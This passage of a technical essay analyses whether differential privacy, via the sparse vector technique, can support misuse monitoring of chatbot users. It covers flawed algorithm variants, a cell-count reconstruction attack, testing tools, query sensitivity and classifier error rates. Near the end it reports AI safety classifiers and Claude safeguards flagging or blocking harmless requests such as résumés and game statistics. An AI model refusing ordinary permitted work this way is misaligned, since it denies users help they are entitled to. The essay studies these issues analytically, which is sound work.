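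A limit on alerts is inconvenient because a provider might use up its alerts in March. The synthetic-data version dropped the limit, but the argument for doing so works only when all the outputs are the same. If every output is ⊥, raising the threshold by Δ covers them all, and if every output is ⊤, lowering it by Δ does. A mixed output would require the threshold to move both ways at once, which is impossible, so only one of the two groups is covered.

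Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) first pointed out these failures in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*. They traced the faulty proofs to a step that calculates the probabilities of the ⊥s and the ⊤s separately and multiplies them, as if each group had its own threshold noise. But all the answers share one noisy threshold, and each carries information about it. For example, after a ⊥ on a high count, the noisy threshold is probably high, which makes a ⊤ on the next query less likely.

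They also built an attack, which is stronger evidence than a counterexample that the problem matters in practice. The attacker divides the population into cells, such as income brackets, and asks for every pair whether one cell's count exceeds the other's by more than the threshold. The answers sort the cells into groups with similar counts. The attacker then obtains a properly noised total for each group, divides it by the number of cells and rounds to a whole number. Even with ε at 0.1, on four real datasets, including one of personal medical expenses, this recovered the exact count for at least 96% of the cells with zero to five records, which are small enough to identify people.

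Chen and Machanavajjhala ran the attack on a gate without query noise. They argued that query noise would not help much, because an attacker with unlimited questions can repeat each one and take the majority answer. Lyu and colleagues later found a mistake in the formal proof for the noisy case, which they noticed only because the same reasoning would have implied that the correct algorithm is not private either. The conclusion was still right, and they gave a valid proof of it. Since even the paper that exposed the errors contained one, a provider has good reason not to design its own version.

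Kaplan and colleagues preserve privacy through many alerts by limiting how many alerts any one person's data can contribute to, instead of limiting the total number of alerts. In the simplest form, whenever a query gives ⊤, the algorithm deletes from its working data every record that the query counted. Account A can then influence at most one alert, and after that the runs with and without A are identical. In the full version, a record stays until it has contributed to k alerts. The privacy loss then grows roughly with the square root of k, regardless of the total number of alerts, though the guarantee needs a small δ.

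This could suit a provider that faces many separate campaigns, each with its own accounts. It would be worse at following one ring that moves from spam to forged documents, because the ring's accounts would drop out of the counts after the first k alerts. Innocent accounts that asked about the same topics would also drop out.

**Query noise not scaled with c.** The itemset-mining version kept the alert limit c but did not increase the query noise with it. The algorithm is still differentially private, but its true ε is much larger than the stated one. It uses ε/4 for the threshold and adds query noise of scale Δ/ε₂, where ε₂ = 3ε/4. Each alert still needs a shift of 2Δ, which adds 2ε₂ = 1.5ε to the privacy loss. With c alerts, the total is ε/4 + 1.5cε = (1 + 6c)ε/4.

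For c = 50, the smallest value in that work, the factor is about 75. A provider that advertised ε = 0.1 would actually have an ε of about 7.5, and an observer's odds could rise roughly 1,850-fold instead of 1.1-fold. For plain counts, where each alert needs a shift of only Δ, the factor is (1 + 3c)/4, or about 38, and the odds could rise 44-fold. This mistake is the easiest of the four to make, because the noise looks right for a single alert and the results look accurate.

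### Testing code for violations

A provider's engineers could make any of these mistakes themselves, copy them from a published paper, or implement a correct algorithm incorrectly. Statistical tests can find many such errors by running the code and checking its outputs against the definition of differential privacy.

The tool by Ding and colleagues first generates pairs of short lists of query answers that could come from neighbouring datasets, such as five 1s and five 2s. It then runs the code 100,000 times on each list and looks for an event, such as a certain number of ⊤s, whose frequency differs suspiciously between the two. Finally, it runs the code another 500,000 times on each list and tests that one event. It uses new runs for the test because some of the many events it searched through would look suspicious by chance.

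For the final test, suppose the event occurred c₁ times on the first list and c₂ times on the second. Differential privacy allows the first probability to be up to e^ε times the second. The tool therefore keeps each of the c₁ occurrences with probability 1/e^ε and discards the rest. If the code is exactly at the limit, the reduced count should behave like c₂, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test of two proportions, checks whether it is too high. The tool would easily catch the counterexample above for the version without query noise, because in 500,000 runs, ⊥ followed by ⊤ would occur about 98,000 times on one dataset and never on the other.

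Ding and colleagues tried the tool on the correct algorithm and the four faulty versions. It found no violation in the correct one at its stated ε and rejected the other four. Each test took between 2 and 23 seconds. For the version whose noise ignores c, with one alert allowed and a stated ε of 0.7, the tool found violations up to about 1.1, close to the true ε of 1.225 given by the formula.

That test used c = 1, where the error is smallest, because the tool works better with little noise. A gate with c = 50 can be off by a factor of 75, but the outputs that show the full error may contain dozens of alerts in a particular pattern and could be very rare. The tool also detected violations less easily in the version that releases the noisy value, because they have low probability. Ding and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare violations and cannot catch a programmer who deliberately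 hides a back door.

*Monitoring Violations of Differential Privacy over Time* (2025) cites newer tools, including DP-Sniper, Eureka and DP-Auditorium. All of them are limited because an auditor who sees only outputs usually checks one chosen pair of neighbouring datasets, while the definition of differential privacy covers all pairs, as *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) explains. Passing a test is therefore only moderate evidence that the code is right, although failing one proves that it is wrong.

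A failed test may also leave the engineers unsure what to fix. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) therefore proposes tests that check some of the program's internals. It finds that most violations have one of four causes: private data leaking into code that should not depend on them, a miscalculated sensitivity, the wrong amount of noise, or a faulty basic component. The first two seem especially likely in a misuse gate, which needs a lot of code to compute the count from the conversations.

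The opposite approach is to prove the algorithm correct by computer. Barthe and colleagues did this for AboveThreshold with whole-number noise, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. They considered the existing handwritten proofs hard to understand and prone to error, and the history of the sparse vector technique supports their view. A provider could start from a verified algorithm and then test its own code, since the proof doesn't show that the deployed program follows the algorithm.

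### The conditions of the theorem

Even correct code gives the guarantee only if the provider uses it in the way the theorem assumes. There are six conditions.

1. One protected unit can change the answer to any query by at most Δ, and the noise matches this Δ. If an account can really change a count by five and the engineers set the noise for one, the true ε is five times the stated one.

2. The analyst chooses queries without looking at the raw data, except through the gate's earlier outputs. The queries may depend on those outputs because the proof compares the two datasets for the same output string, which leads to the same next question on both. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly define the guarantee for the whole transcript, questions included. This condition is difficult for a misuse team. If a reviewer reads one user's conversation, notices an odd phrase and asks the gate how many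 accounts have used it, the question itself reveals something about that user, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Several gates may run side by side and influence each other's questions, however. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* cites a theorem on concurrent composition that allows one to add up the costs as if the algorithms had run one after another.

3. The gate releases only ⊤ or ⊥. The noisy threshold, the noisy counts and any list of near misses must stay hidden from everyone the guarantee is meant to protect against. An ordinary debugging log that records the noisy values would break this condition if analysts could open it.

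4. The gate stops after c alerts. Starting it again on the same accounts is a new run, with a new cost that adds to the old one.

5. The unit of privacy stays the same from the calculation of Δ to the guarantee that the provider advertises.

6. The curator, the party that holds the raw data and runs the algorithm, is trustworthy. Dwork and colleagues assume a "trusted and trustworthy curator" from the first sentence of their abstract. In misuse monitoring the curator is normally the provider itself. The theorem limits what analysts and outsiders can learn from the gate's answers, but it does not restrict what the provider's staff can read in the database behind it.

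## Why the guarantee prevents reliable flags on one person

To find someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, a provider could run one query per account through AboveThreshold. A classifier would give each account a misuse score, and the query for account A would return 1 if A's score is high and 0 otherwise. One account can change this answer by at most 1, so the query has the sensitivity that AboveThreshold requires.

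The gate would flag a guilty account only slightly more often than an innocent one. With ε = 1, the threshold noise has scale 2 and the query noise has scale 4, which tends to swamp the difference between an innocent account's answer of 0 and a guilty account's answer of 1. To keep the chance of flagging an innocent account down to 1 in 10,000 per query, the provider would have to set the threshold at about 35, even though no answer can exceed 1. A guilty account would then have a 1.28 in 10,000 chance of triggering an alert. The gate also stops at its first alert, so on a list of a billion accounts it would probably check some tens of thousands and then stop at an innocent one.

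The definition of differential privacy limits how reliably any algorithm can flag one person, so a less noisy alternative to AboveThreshold would still be subject to that limit.

### The bound for one account

Take a dataset that contains the conversations of a guilty account A, and a neighbouring dataset without them. Applied to the set of all outputs that flag A, the definition gives

Pr[flag on A, with A's data] ≤ e^ε · Pr[flag on A, without A's data] + δ.

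The second probability may look odd, because an account with no data could hardly deserve a flag. But an account that sends nothing all week is in exactly this position, and it is innocent. If the provider promises that no innocent account faces a false-flag chance above p, the promise covers idle accounts too, and so

chance of flagging A if guilty ≤ e^ε · p + δ.

Under the replace-one convention, swapping A's guilty history for an innocent one gives the same result. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) states the inequality in terms of false alarms and missed detections. The inequality holds for any type of noise and any classifier, so even a classifier that never made a mistake would not help.

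When δ = 0, a gate with ε = 1 and a false-flag chance of 1 in 10,000 can flag a guilty account with probability at most 2.7 in 10,000. To catch 90% of guilty accounts at the same false-flag rate, e^ε must be at least 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000, so ε must be at least ln 9,000, or about 9.1. For the same 90% catch rate with only one false flag per million innocent accounts, ε must be at least 13.7.

The definition also limits a provider that is willing to accept more false flags and let reviewers sort them out. It applies to the absence of a flag as well, so the chance that an innocent account goes unflagged can be at most e^ε times the chance that a guilty one does. If ε = 1 and the provider wants to miss only 10% of guilty accounts, at most 27% of innocent accounts can go unflagged, and the provider would have to flag at least 73% of them.

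| ε | Highest detection rate with false flags at 1 in 10,000 | Lowest false-flag rate that allows 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011% | 89% |
| 1 | 0.027% | 73% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.61% |
| 9.1 | 90% | 0.01% |

At ε = 5, the guarantee gives users little protection but still prevents the provider from flagging offenders reliably. An observer's suspicion of a particular user can rise from 10% to 94%, yet a provider that catches 90% of offenders among 1.2 billion users must also flag about seven million innocent people. The observer already has a suspect and so needs much less evidence than the provider, which has to start from a billion accounts.

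*Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) considers an attacker who must decide between two candidates for a victim's data and makes both kinds of error equally often. The lowest possible error rate is close to 50% when ε is near 0 and almost zero when ε is 5 or more. At ε = 5 it is 0.67%, which is excellent for an attacker with one victim but would give a provider scanning 1.2 billion accounts eight million false flags.

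Even at ε = 9.1, reviewers would get 120,000 false flags, as many as a non-private classifier with the same error rate would produce. If 1,000 of the 1.2 billion accounts were dangerous, the gate could flag 900 of them, but more than 99% of all flags would be wrong.

### Why a better algorithm would not help

A simple algorithm reaches the bound exactly. It flags each account separately, with probability 1 in 10,000 if the account's score is low and 2.718 in 10,000 if it is high. The algorithm is differentially private with ε = 1 and does better than AboveThreshold at this task, but it is still useless.

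No algorithm can beat a limit of this kind and still be differentially private at the stated ε, because the limit restates the definition. An observer could run a statistical test on the algorithm's output to decide whether one person's record was in the data. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the definition as equivalent to requiring that every such test have many false positives or many misses. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) expresses this requirement as a minimum height for the curve that plots misses against false positives. According to *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019), Wasserman and Zhou proposed this interpretation in 2010, and Kairouz and colleagues developed it in 2015.

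A second program that sorts the flags can't beat this limit either, unless it goes back to the raw data. Human reviewers do go back to the raw data, and they can tell a novelist from a murderer much better than the gate can, but they can only review the accounts they receive. With ε = 1, a shortlist that included 90% of the dangerous accounts would also include most users, and the guarantee would not cover what the reviewers read.

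The same amount of randomness distorts a count much less than it distorts a flag on one account, because a count can average out errors over many people and a single flag cannot. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) describes randomised response, a method from the 1960s for surveys about embarrassing subjects. Each person tells the truth with a somewhat higher probability than they lie. For ε = 1, they can be truthful about 73% of the time. Nobody can rely on any one answer, but the errors largely cancel over a million answers, and a researcher who knows the 73% can correct for the rest.

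*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) describes the same difficulty, calling outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and proposes counting outliers instead of identifying them. A provider could likewise learn that about 200 accounts had very high violence scores this week, with an average error of 1 at ε = 1, and notice if the number doubled. The count might justify adding reviewers or changing the model's training, but it would not identify any of the accounts.

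The bound limits only the effect of A's own conversations. If a dozen other users tell the chatbot that A is planning an attack, a private algorithm may be likely to flag A even with A's data removed. Differential privacy allows this kind of inference about a person from everyone else's data. But a provider can hardly rely on such reports, because many lone attackers will not have told a dozen people who then discuss it with a chatbot.

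### What a larger δ would allow

Increasing δ raises the limit on the detection rate by the same amount, but it also weakens the privacy guarantee. At ε = 1, raising the limit from 0.027% to 90% would take a δ of about 0.9. An algorithm that published each account's entire history with probability 0.9 would also satisfy the definition with that δ.

To detect even 1% of guilty accounts, the provider would need a δ of nearly 0.01. With δ = 0.01, an algorithm could publish the full histories of about 12 million of the 1.2 billion users every time it ran. A safe δ, such as one in a trillion, adds only that much to the chance of catching an attacker.

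A guarantee with δ = 0.9 would give innocent users no reason to feel safe, even if the provider used it only to flag guilty accounts. Given a perfect classifier, an algorithm could flag each guilty account with a probability of 90% and never flag an innocent one, and it would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.9. This would be quite good for innocent users, but only because the provider chose that algorithm. The algorithm that publishes histories at random satisfies the same guarantee.

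### Groups of accounts

When g accounts act together, the limit is much looser. One can remove them from the dataset one at a time and apply the definition at each step, which multiplies the factor e^ε by itself g times. Without δ, this gives

chance of an alert with the group ≤ e^(gε) × chance of an alert without it.

Suppose again that the chance of a false alert is 1 in 10,000. At ε = 1, the chance of detecting a group of five accounts is at most 1.5%. The limit rises to 30% for eight accounts and 81% for nine, and at ten it exceeds 100% and so no longer restricts detection. At ε = 1, a provider therefore cannot detect 90% of campaigns that use fewer than 10 accounts. At ε = 0.1, the minimum rises to 92 accounts.

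The minimum holds for every differentially private algorithm, but the sparse vector technique needs larger counts in practice because of its noise. Allowing a small δ makes no real difference, because Vadhan's version of the group bound adds at most g·e^(gε)·δ, which is about two in ten million for ten accounts, ε = 1 and a δ of one in a trillion.

For the forty-account campaign in the example above, ε must be at least 0.23. At ε = 0.1, no algorithm with that false-alert rate could detect the campaign more than 0.55% of the time. A provider therefore has to decide how small a campaign it wants to catch before it promises a value of ε.

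The choice of protected unit matters just as much. Privacy advocates might reasonably ask a provider to protect people instead of accounts, since one person may have several. But if one operator runs all forty accounts, those accounts would then count as a single unit. The limit would fall back to e^ε, and the campaign would be as hard to detect as an attacker with one account. Account-level protection makes it possible to catch such operators, but gives weaker protection to honest people with more than one account.

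Innocent groups lose protection in the same way. Forty members of a toxicology class who ask similar questions get no more protection than forty people planning a poisoning, because the bound depends only on the number of accounts.

### Protecting messages instead of accounts

A provider determined to find individuals could make each message the protected unit. A user who sends m incriminating messages then counts as m units, so the chance of flagging that user is at most e^(mε) times the chance of a false flag.

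At ε = 1 per message, ten messages are enough to make 90% detection possible in principle. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, who described gun violence over several days, might well have sent that many. The woman in Florida allegedly made her threat in one message and mentioned a new gun in another. With two messages, the chance of detection is at most 0.07%, so the system would almost certainly have missed her.

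Message-level protection does not cover anything a user does repeatedly. The number of messages on a subject is also a poor measure of guilt. Someone writing a crime novel may send hundreds of violent messages, and someone going through a divorce may discuss it every evening for months. These people are as easy to single out as a persistent misuser.

Facebook faced a version of this problem when it released data on how people used web links. According to Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, the release protected single actions, such as one user sharing one link. Facebook chose the parameters so that, for each type of action, 99% of users would have a guarantee of ε = 0.41 for everything they did. The remaining 1%, presumably the most active, got a weaker guarantee. That may be acceptable for statistics about links, but in misuse monitoring, the people who raise a sensitive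 topic most often have the most to hide, even if their reasons are innocent.

Units based on time have the same weakness. Google's reports on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic used ε = 2.64 per user per day, according to Ted. Anyone who appeared in the data on four days had a total ε of 10.56, which is more than the 9.1 needed for 90% detection. Google published only aggregate statistics, so this doesn't mean anyone could detect individuals from them. If a provider ran a gate with ε = 1 per account every week, then after ten weeks the definition would no longer rule out reliable detection of a persistent misuser or anyone else.

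### Accepting a large ε

The provider could also keep the account as the unit and simply set ε to 9.1. This would not be unusual by the standards of real deployments. Khavkin and Toch, in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, surveyed 140 commercial and governmental uses and found a median ε of 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits. The median in academic papers was 0.1. Some individual systems go well beyond 9.1:

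| System | ε | Protected unit |
|---|---|---|
| US broadband coverage (Microsoft) | 0.2 | User |
| Workplace and home locations (US Census Bureau) | 8.6 | Person |
| Births in 2014 (Israel's Ministry of Health) | 9.98 | Single-baby birth |
| Trafficking victims and perpetrators (Microsoft and the UN's migration agency) | 12 | Victim |
| New words typed on iPhones and Macs (Apple) | 16 | One user's data for one day |
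| Audience statistics for marketers (LinkedIn) | 34.9 | One user's data for one month, per analyst |

The figures in the table are from Ted, and several of these systems also have a small δ. The figures don't show that an ε of 9.1 is safe. In its draft guidelines, NIST (2023) regards an ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. It warns that large values may not provide meaningful privacy, but says they sometimes do.

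More importantly, most of these systems publish statistics that combine many people's data, and the actual risk to any one person may be far below the limit. For example, when Google looks for new words to add to its phone keyboard, each phone adds its own noise at ε = 10, but after the system combines reports from many phones, the guarantee for the output is ε = 0.32 (with a tiny δ). A flag on a named account can't benefit from such mixing. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue that current ways of reporting the guarantee in machine learning give an incomplete and potentially misleading picture, and make systems difficult to compare. Comparing a misuse flag with the keyboard system by ε alone would be misleading in this way.

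Flagging an individual account is itself a successful attack on that account's privacy. A gate with 90% detection and a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000 multiplies the odds of guilt by 9,000 whenever it flags someone, which raises a suspicion of 0.1% to 90%. A large ε is often defended on the grounds that known attacks reveal less than the worst case that ε allows, but that defense does not apply to individual flags.

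Outsiders can use this limit to check a provider's promises. Suppose a company advertised ε = 1 per account with a negligible δ, and also reported that the same private system caught half of all dangerous users while falsely flagging 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. The two claims could not both be true, because that detection rate would require an ε of at least ln 5,000, or about 8.5. Researchers who audit private algorithms use the same reasoning to turn observed error rates into a lower bound on the true ε.

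An accurate gate with ε = 9.1 might do little harm to innocent users, since very few of them would get a flag and the output for the rest would reveal only that they had probably done nothing wrong. But an equally accurate gate for finding people who had asked about abortion or bankruptcy could have the same ε, so users would have to trust the provider to look only for misuse, much as they do now. A provider that wants to flag individuals would do better to run an ordinary classifier, say openly that differential privacy does not cover it, and protect users through rules about who may read the results.

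### Whether misusers deserve the guarantee

This limit follows from the purpose of differential privacy, which is to stop an output from depending much on one person's data. A reliable flag on one person has to depend on that person's data. Vadhan concludes that differential privacy is "not an achievable privacy notion" when the aim is to act on a specific individual. He mentions a potential terrorist, a candidate for a drug trial and a promising customer. The same mathematics applies to all three, because the definition does not depend on whether there is a good reason to single someone out.

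In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) object to giving everyone the same privacy rights, writing that few people would argue that actual terrorists should have them. If they are right, much of the difficulty above comes from giving a right to people who have no claim to it. A user planning a mass shooting certainly has a very weak claim to keep the plan secret from people who could prevent it.

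I think most users would agree, but the provider doesn't know which accounts belong to such people until it has examined them.

Everyone whose account is searched has an interest in how the search works, and nearly all of them are innocent. Kearns and colleagues accept that identifying targets takes a resource-intensive investigation, and they propose a variant of differential privacy that withholds the guarantee only from the targeted group.

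## Turning conversations into counts the gate can test

AboveThreshold compares numbers, so a provider that wants to use it to detect misuse campaigns must first reduce millions of conversations to a number that one account can change by at most Δ. *Plume* (2022), which describes a Google system for private statistics, notes that research on differential privacy usually assumes this step has already been done.

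A count of distinct accounts meets the requirement with Δ = 1. The provider can compute it as follows:

1. Write down a category, such as requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, and fix a classifier that decides whether a conversation belongs to it.
2. Run the classifier on each conversation separately, without showing it any other user's conversations.
3. Give each account a 1 if at least one of its conversations this week belongs to the category, and a 0 otherwise.
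4. Add up the ones.

The query is f(D) = Σ h(Dₐ), where Dₐ is the data of account a and h is 0 or 1. Removing an account deletes one term and leaves the others unchanged, so the total changes by at most 1. This bound holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, for example if it flips a coin for each conversation.

The function h can use anything in one account's data. It could require five matching conversations instead of one. It could also check whether a conversation's embedding lies within a fixed distance of the embedding of a written description. Adding a category would then take only a sentence of text. Clio computes its summaries and embeddings one conversation at a time, so a gate could reuse them.

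An account can count towards any number of categories, because the sparse vector technique only needs a limit on how much one account can change each count. When the counts themselves are published, the noise depends on how many of them one person can affect, so *Plume* limits each user to a fixed number of categories, and *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) limits each user's records over the entire data stream.

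An analyst looking for campaigns may prefer to test how much a count has risen since last week. One account can change the rise by at most 1, because it adds 0 or 1 to each week's count. But an account that was active only last week increases last week's rise and lowers this week's. Lyu and colleagues allow the query noise to be halved only when adding an account moves all the answers in the same direction, as it does for plain counts, so a gate that tests rises needs the full noise.

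### Queries that break the bound

A query that counts messages instead of accounts needs a cap on each account's messages. A cap of b gives Δ = b, so the noise is b times as large as for a count of accounts. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) explains that having no cap adds too much noise, while a tight cap discards useful data and biases the result. Real data make the choice harder because the largest values are often orders of magnitude above the median, as *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii, 2024) notes.

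A higher cap doesn't make a campaign easier to distinguish from the noise. With a cap of ten, forty accounts that each send ten matching messages add 400 to the count instead of 40, but the noise is also ten times as large. A higher cap does give persistent accounts more weight than innocent accounts that matched once, but the provider can get much the same benefit with Δ = 1 by counting only accounts that sent at least ten matching messages.

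The choice of cap can leak data. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* mentions the 99th percentile of records per user as a possible value. Amin and colleagues warn that deriving a cap from the data without a private algorithm breaks the formal guarantee, even if the cap looks reasonable.

Using a percentile inside the query causes a more obvious problem. Suppose the query counts matching accounts that sent more messages than the 99th percentile of all users, and 500 matching accounts sent exactly 300 messages. If adding account A lowers the percentile from 300 to 299, all 500 enter the count at once, although the engineers set the noise for a change of 1.

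The simplest solution is to fix the cutoff in advance. If it has to come from the data, *The Fienberg Problem* (Dwork and Ullman, 2018) describes a suitable method, propose-test-release. The algorithm computes how many accounts would have to change before the percentile moved, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to that number, and releases the percentile only if the noisy number exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ at one in a trillion, the noisy number must exceed about 276. On a service with a billion users, the percentile would usually pass this test easily, because message counts are whole numbers and very many accounts share each value.

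Clusters cause the same problem as percentiles. K-means places each centre at the average of the conversations assigned to it, so adding one conversation moves a centre slightly and may cause others near the boundary to switch clusters. Further rounds of the algorithm can spread the change to other clusters. The number of accounts in an ordinary Clio cluster therefore has no useful bound on its sensitivity.

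The bound can fail even if the classifier processes one conversation at a time. If the provider trained it on users' conversations, including A's, then leaving out A's would have produced a slightly different classifier. It might label thousands of other accounts differently, so any term in the sum could change.

Training classifiers on real use probably improves detection. Anthropic says in its *voluntary commitments* that it regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers, based on how people use its models. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), from an archive of company policies, quotes an Anthropic clause under which classifiers are updated based on data from the company's monitoring system. A gate built on such classifiers would have Δ = 1, and therefore the full guarantee, only for accounts outside the training data.

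The provider could train on invented or public conversations instead. It could also limit each user to at most b examples, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes, train the classifier with differential privacy, and add the training ε to the gate's ε. Training only on last year's conversations would not be enough, because the guarantee must cover all of an account's data and many of last year's accounts are still active.

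Shared conversations can let one user's data change the count by more than 1. If five colleagues take part in a conversation that matches, all five accounts get a 1. Removing one colleague's data removes the conversation, so the count may fall by five. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) handles records that belong to several users by keeping as many as possible while limiting each user to at most b of them. A provider could also classify each account using only what that participant typed, which keeps Δ at 1 but loses much of the context.

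### Where the questions come from

Even if every query has the right sensitivity, the choice of queries can reveal private data. This is the main gap in the guarantee for text, because the possible categories are unlimited and someone has to choose among them.

*Make Up Your Mind* (Bun, Steinke and Ullman, 2016) distinguishes three ways of submitting queries. The analyst may submit them all at once, fix them in advance but reveal them one by one, or choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. The sparse vector technique works even in the third setting, which the paper proves can be much harder than the others for certain kinds of query. For example, after an alert about fake reviews, an analyst may ask about fake reviews of restaurants. The privacy proof allows this, provided the choice of question depends on the conversations only through the earlier answers.

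One tempting way to break this rule is to have a language model read the week's conversations, list worrying categories and submit each one to the gate. Suppose A is the only user who asked how to extract poison from lily of the valley, and the model adds this as a category. Anyone who sees the list learns that somebody asked, even if the gate answers ⊥. Without A's data, the model would almost certainly not have written that category, so the list is not differentially private for any reasonable ε.

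Hiding the list would not solve the problem. Suppose the model picks one category a day and analysts see only the gate's answer. Without A's conversation, the model would have picked a category with 5 accounts, but A's conversation leads it to pick one with 5,000. One account has changed the tested number by 4,995, and the noise is far too small to hide this.

Human analysts create the same difficulty. Dwork and Ullman's title refers to the problem of letting a trusted analyst, such as the statistician Stephen Fienberg, look at raw data and then safely publish findings. One unusual record might lead him to publish a table he would never otherwise have examined. His choice of table then reveals the record, even if every figure in it has proper noise. Misuse reviewers are in this position whenever they read flagged conversations and then suggest new queries.

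A fully private investigation, which Dwork and Ullman call the obvious antidote, may be impractical. An analyst typically makes dozens of exploratory queries before settling on a question, and Amin and colleagues estimate that one such session could easily reach a privacy loss of ε = 50. The gate's ⊥ answers add much less privacy loss, but an analyst who guesses a category and gets ⊥ learns little about what to try next.

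**Fixed policy categories.** The provider can write its queries from its usage policy before looking at any conversations, so the queries don't depend on any user's data and the proof applies in full. But if the classifier flags only policy violations, it will miss campaigns like the spam network that Clio found, in which no individual conversation broke the rules. The categories therefore have to cover ordinary subjects as well as forbidden ones, and even a long list will omit kinds of misuse that people invent later.

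**Outside threat reports.** Security researchers, police and other AI companies describe new schemes, and an analyst can turn each description into a query. A newspaper article is also a safe source, even if it is about one of the provider's users, as long as the information did not come from the provider's data. The Florida case described above would fail this test because it became public through Anthropic's monitoring, which flagged the woman's messages. A query based on news of her arrest would therefore depend on her conversations. Outside reports can arrive late, and they miss schemes that so far exist only on the provider's service.

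**Private clustering.** An algorithm can choose cluster centres with differential privacy and then assign each conversation to the nearest one. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) does this with chatbot conversations. Once the centres are public, the number of accounts in a cluster has Δ = 1 again. This method can find subjects nobody thought of if they are common enough to affect the noisy centres. The clustering uses some of the privacy budget. *URANIA*'s guarantee covers a single conversation, so a provider that promises account-level protection would need more noise or a cap on conversations per account.

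Dwork and Ullman propose splitting the data at random into separate slices, one per analyst. Without conferring, each analyst votes for one item on a fixed list, and a differentially private algorithm picks the winner. Each person's data can affect only one vote, so the choice reveals little about anyone. If all the analysts agree, 16 of them are enough at ε = 1 for the algorithm to pick their item from 100 options with 95% probability. With about a billion options, it would take 48.

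Dwork and Ullman admit that one analyst could hardly forget each slice before starting the next. Language models suit the scheme better, because a provider can start a fresh copy on each slice with no memory of the others. The scheme still fails for small campaigns. If 16 copies divide the data by account, each gets only two or three of a forty-account campaign's accounts among millions of others and is unlikely to detect them. If the copies can propose any category, the winner needs a lead of about 55 votes at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹². That requires at least as many slices as votes, so some slices would contain no accounts from the campaign.

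**Accounts already flagged.** Reviewers could draw categories only from accounts that an ordinary classifier has flagged individually. If each flag depends only on that account's own conversations, an unflagged account doesn't influence the questions and keeps its full protection. Flagged accounts, including those flagged by mistake, lose that protection. This method finds new schemes only when some participants do something the existing classifier detects.

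A small campaign of a new kind could escape all five methods. Looking for it probably requires a tool like Clio, which works outside the guarantee. If the provider bases later queries on what that tool finds, it should not claim that the guarantee for those queries protects the people whose conversations suggested them.

### Classifier errors in the count

The gate's noise protects privacy but doesn't correct or measure the classifier's errors, which can be much larger than the noise. Suppose a million accounts use the service in a week and the classifier wrongly matches 0.1% of innocent ones, producing about 1,000 false matches. If the classifier also catches all forty accounts in a campaign, the gate tests a total of about 1,040. With a threshold of 40, it would almost certainly raise an alert in the first week even without a campaign.

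A threshold above 1,000 doesn't fully solve this, because the background varies. If the classifier's errors are independent, the background has a standard deviation of about 32, and it would reach 1,040 in roughly one week in ten even without a campaign. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.104% would also add forty matches. A better classifier or a narrower category helps far more than a larger ε. With one false match per 100,000 accounts, the background would be about ten, and forty more accounts would be obvious.

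A classifier's error rate per conversation can understate its error rate per account. If it wrongly matches 0.1% of conversations and an innocent account has twenty a week, the chance of at least one false match is about 2%. A million such accounts would produce nearly 20,000 background matches, not the 1,000 expected if 0.1% were the rate per account. Requiring two matching conversations would reduce this to about 190, again assuming independent errors.

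Clio's results suggest that classifier errors are not independent. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score a random sample of Claude.ai conversations for concern on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures broadly agreed but differed considerably on some clusters.

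The classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information and Anthropic forbids using Claude to track people. They also flagged programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. Someone who plays the game every evening could produce a false match each time, so requiring two matches would not remove that account from the count. These errors can also rise and fall together. If many people update their résumés in January, job applications rather than misuse may push the number of matches past the threshold.

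The classifiers also missed some content, often failing to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues present both as likely cases of underflagging. If a classifier flagged a campaign's conversations at these rates, forty accounts with one conversation each would add only about 24 or 12 to the count.

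The comparison depends on treating Claude's concern scores as the truth. To check those scores, the team had people score 200 conversations, half of which the safety systems had flagged. The rank correlation between the human scores and Claude's was 0.84. That agreement is good enough to find clusters where a classifier behaves oddly, but neither correlation gives a false-positive rate that a provider could use in the calculation above.

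Recent error rates for deployed classifiers are hard to find. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic's June 2026 figure for its model Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. This rate includes correct triggers, so it only sets an upper limit on false ones. For a million accounts with one session each, the limit is 50,000 false triggers. Safeguards that block answers may also be more cautious than a classifier designed for counting. Anthropic's total of banned accounts doesn't give an error rate either, because it doesn't separate correct bans from mistaken ones.

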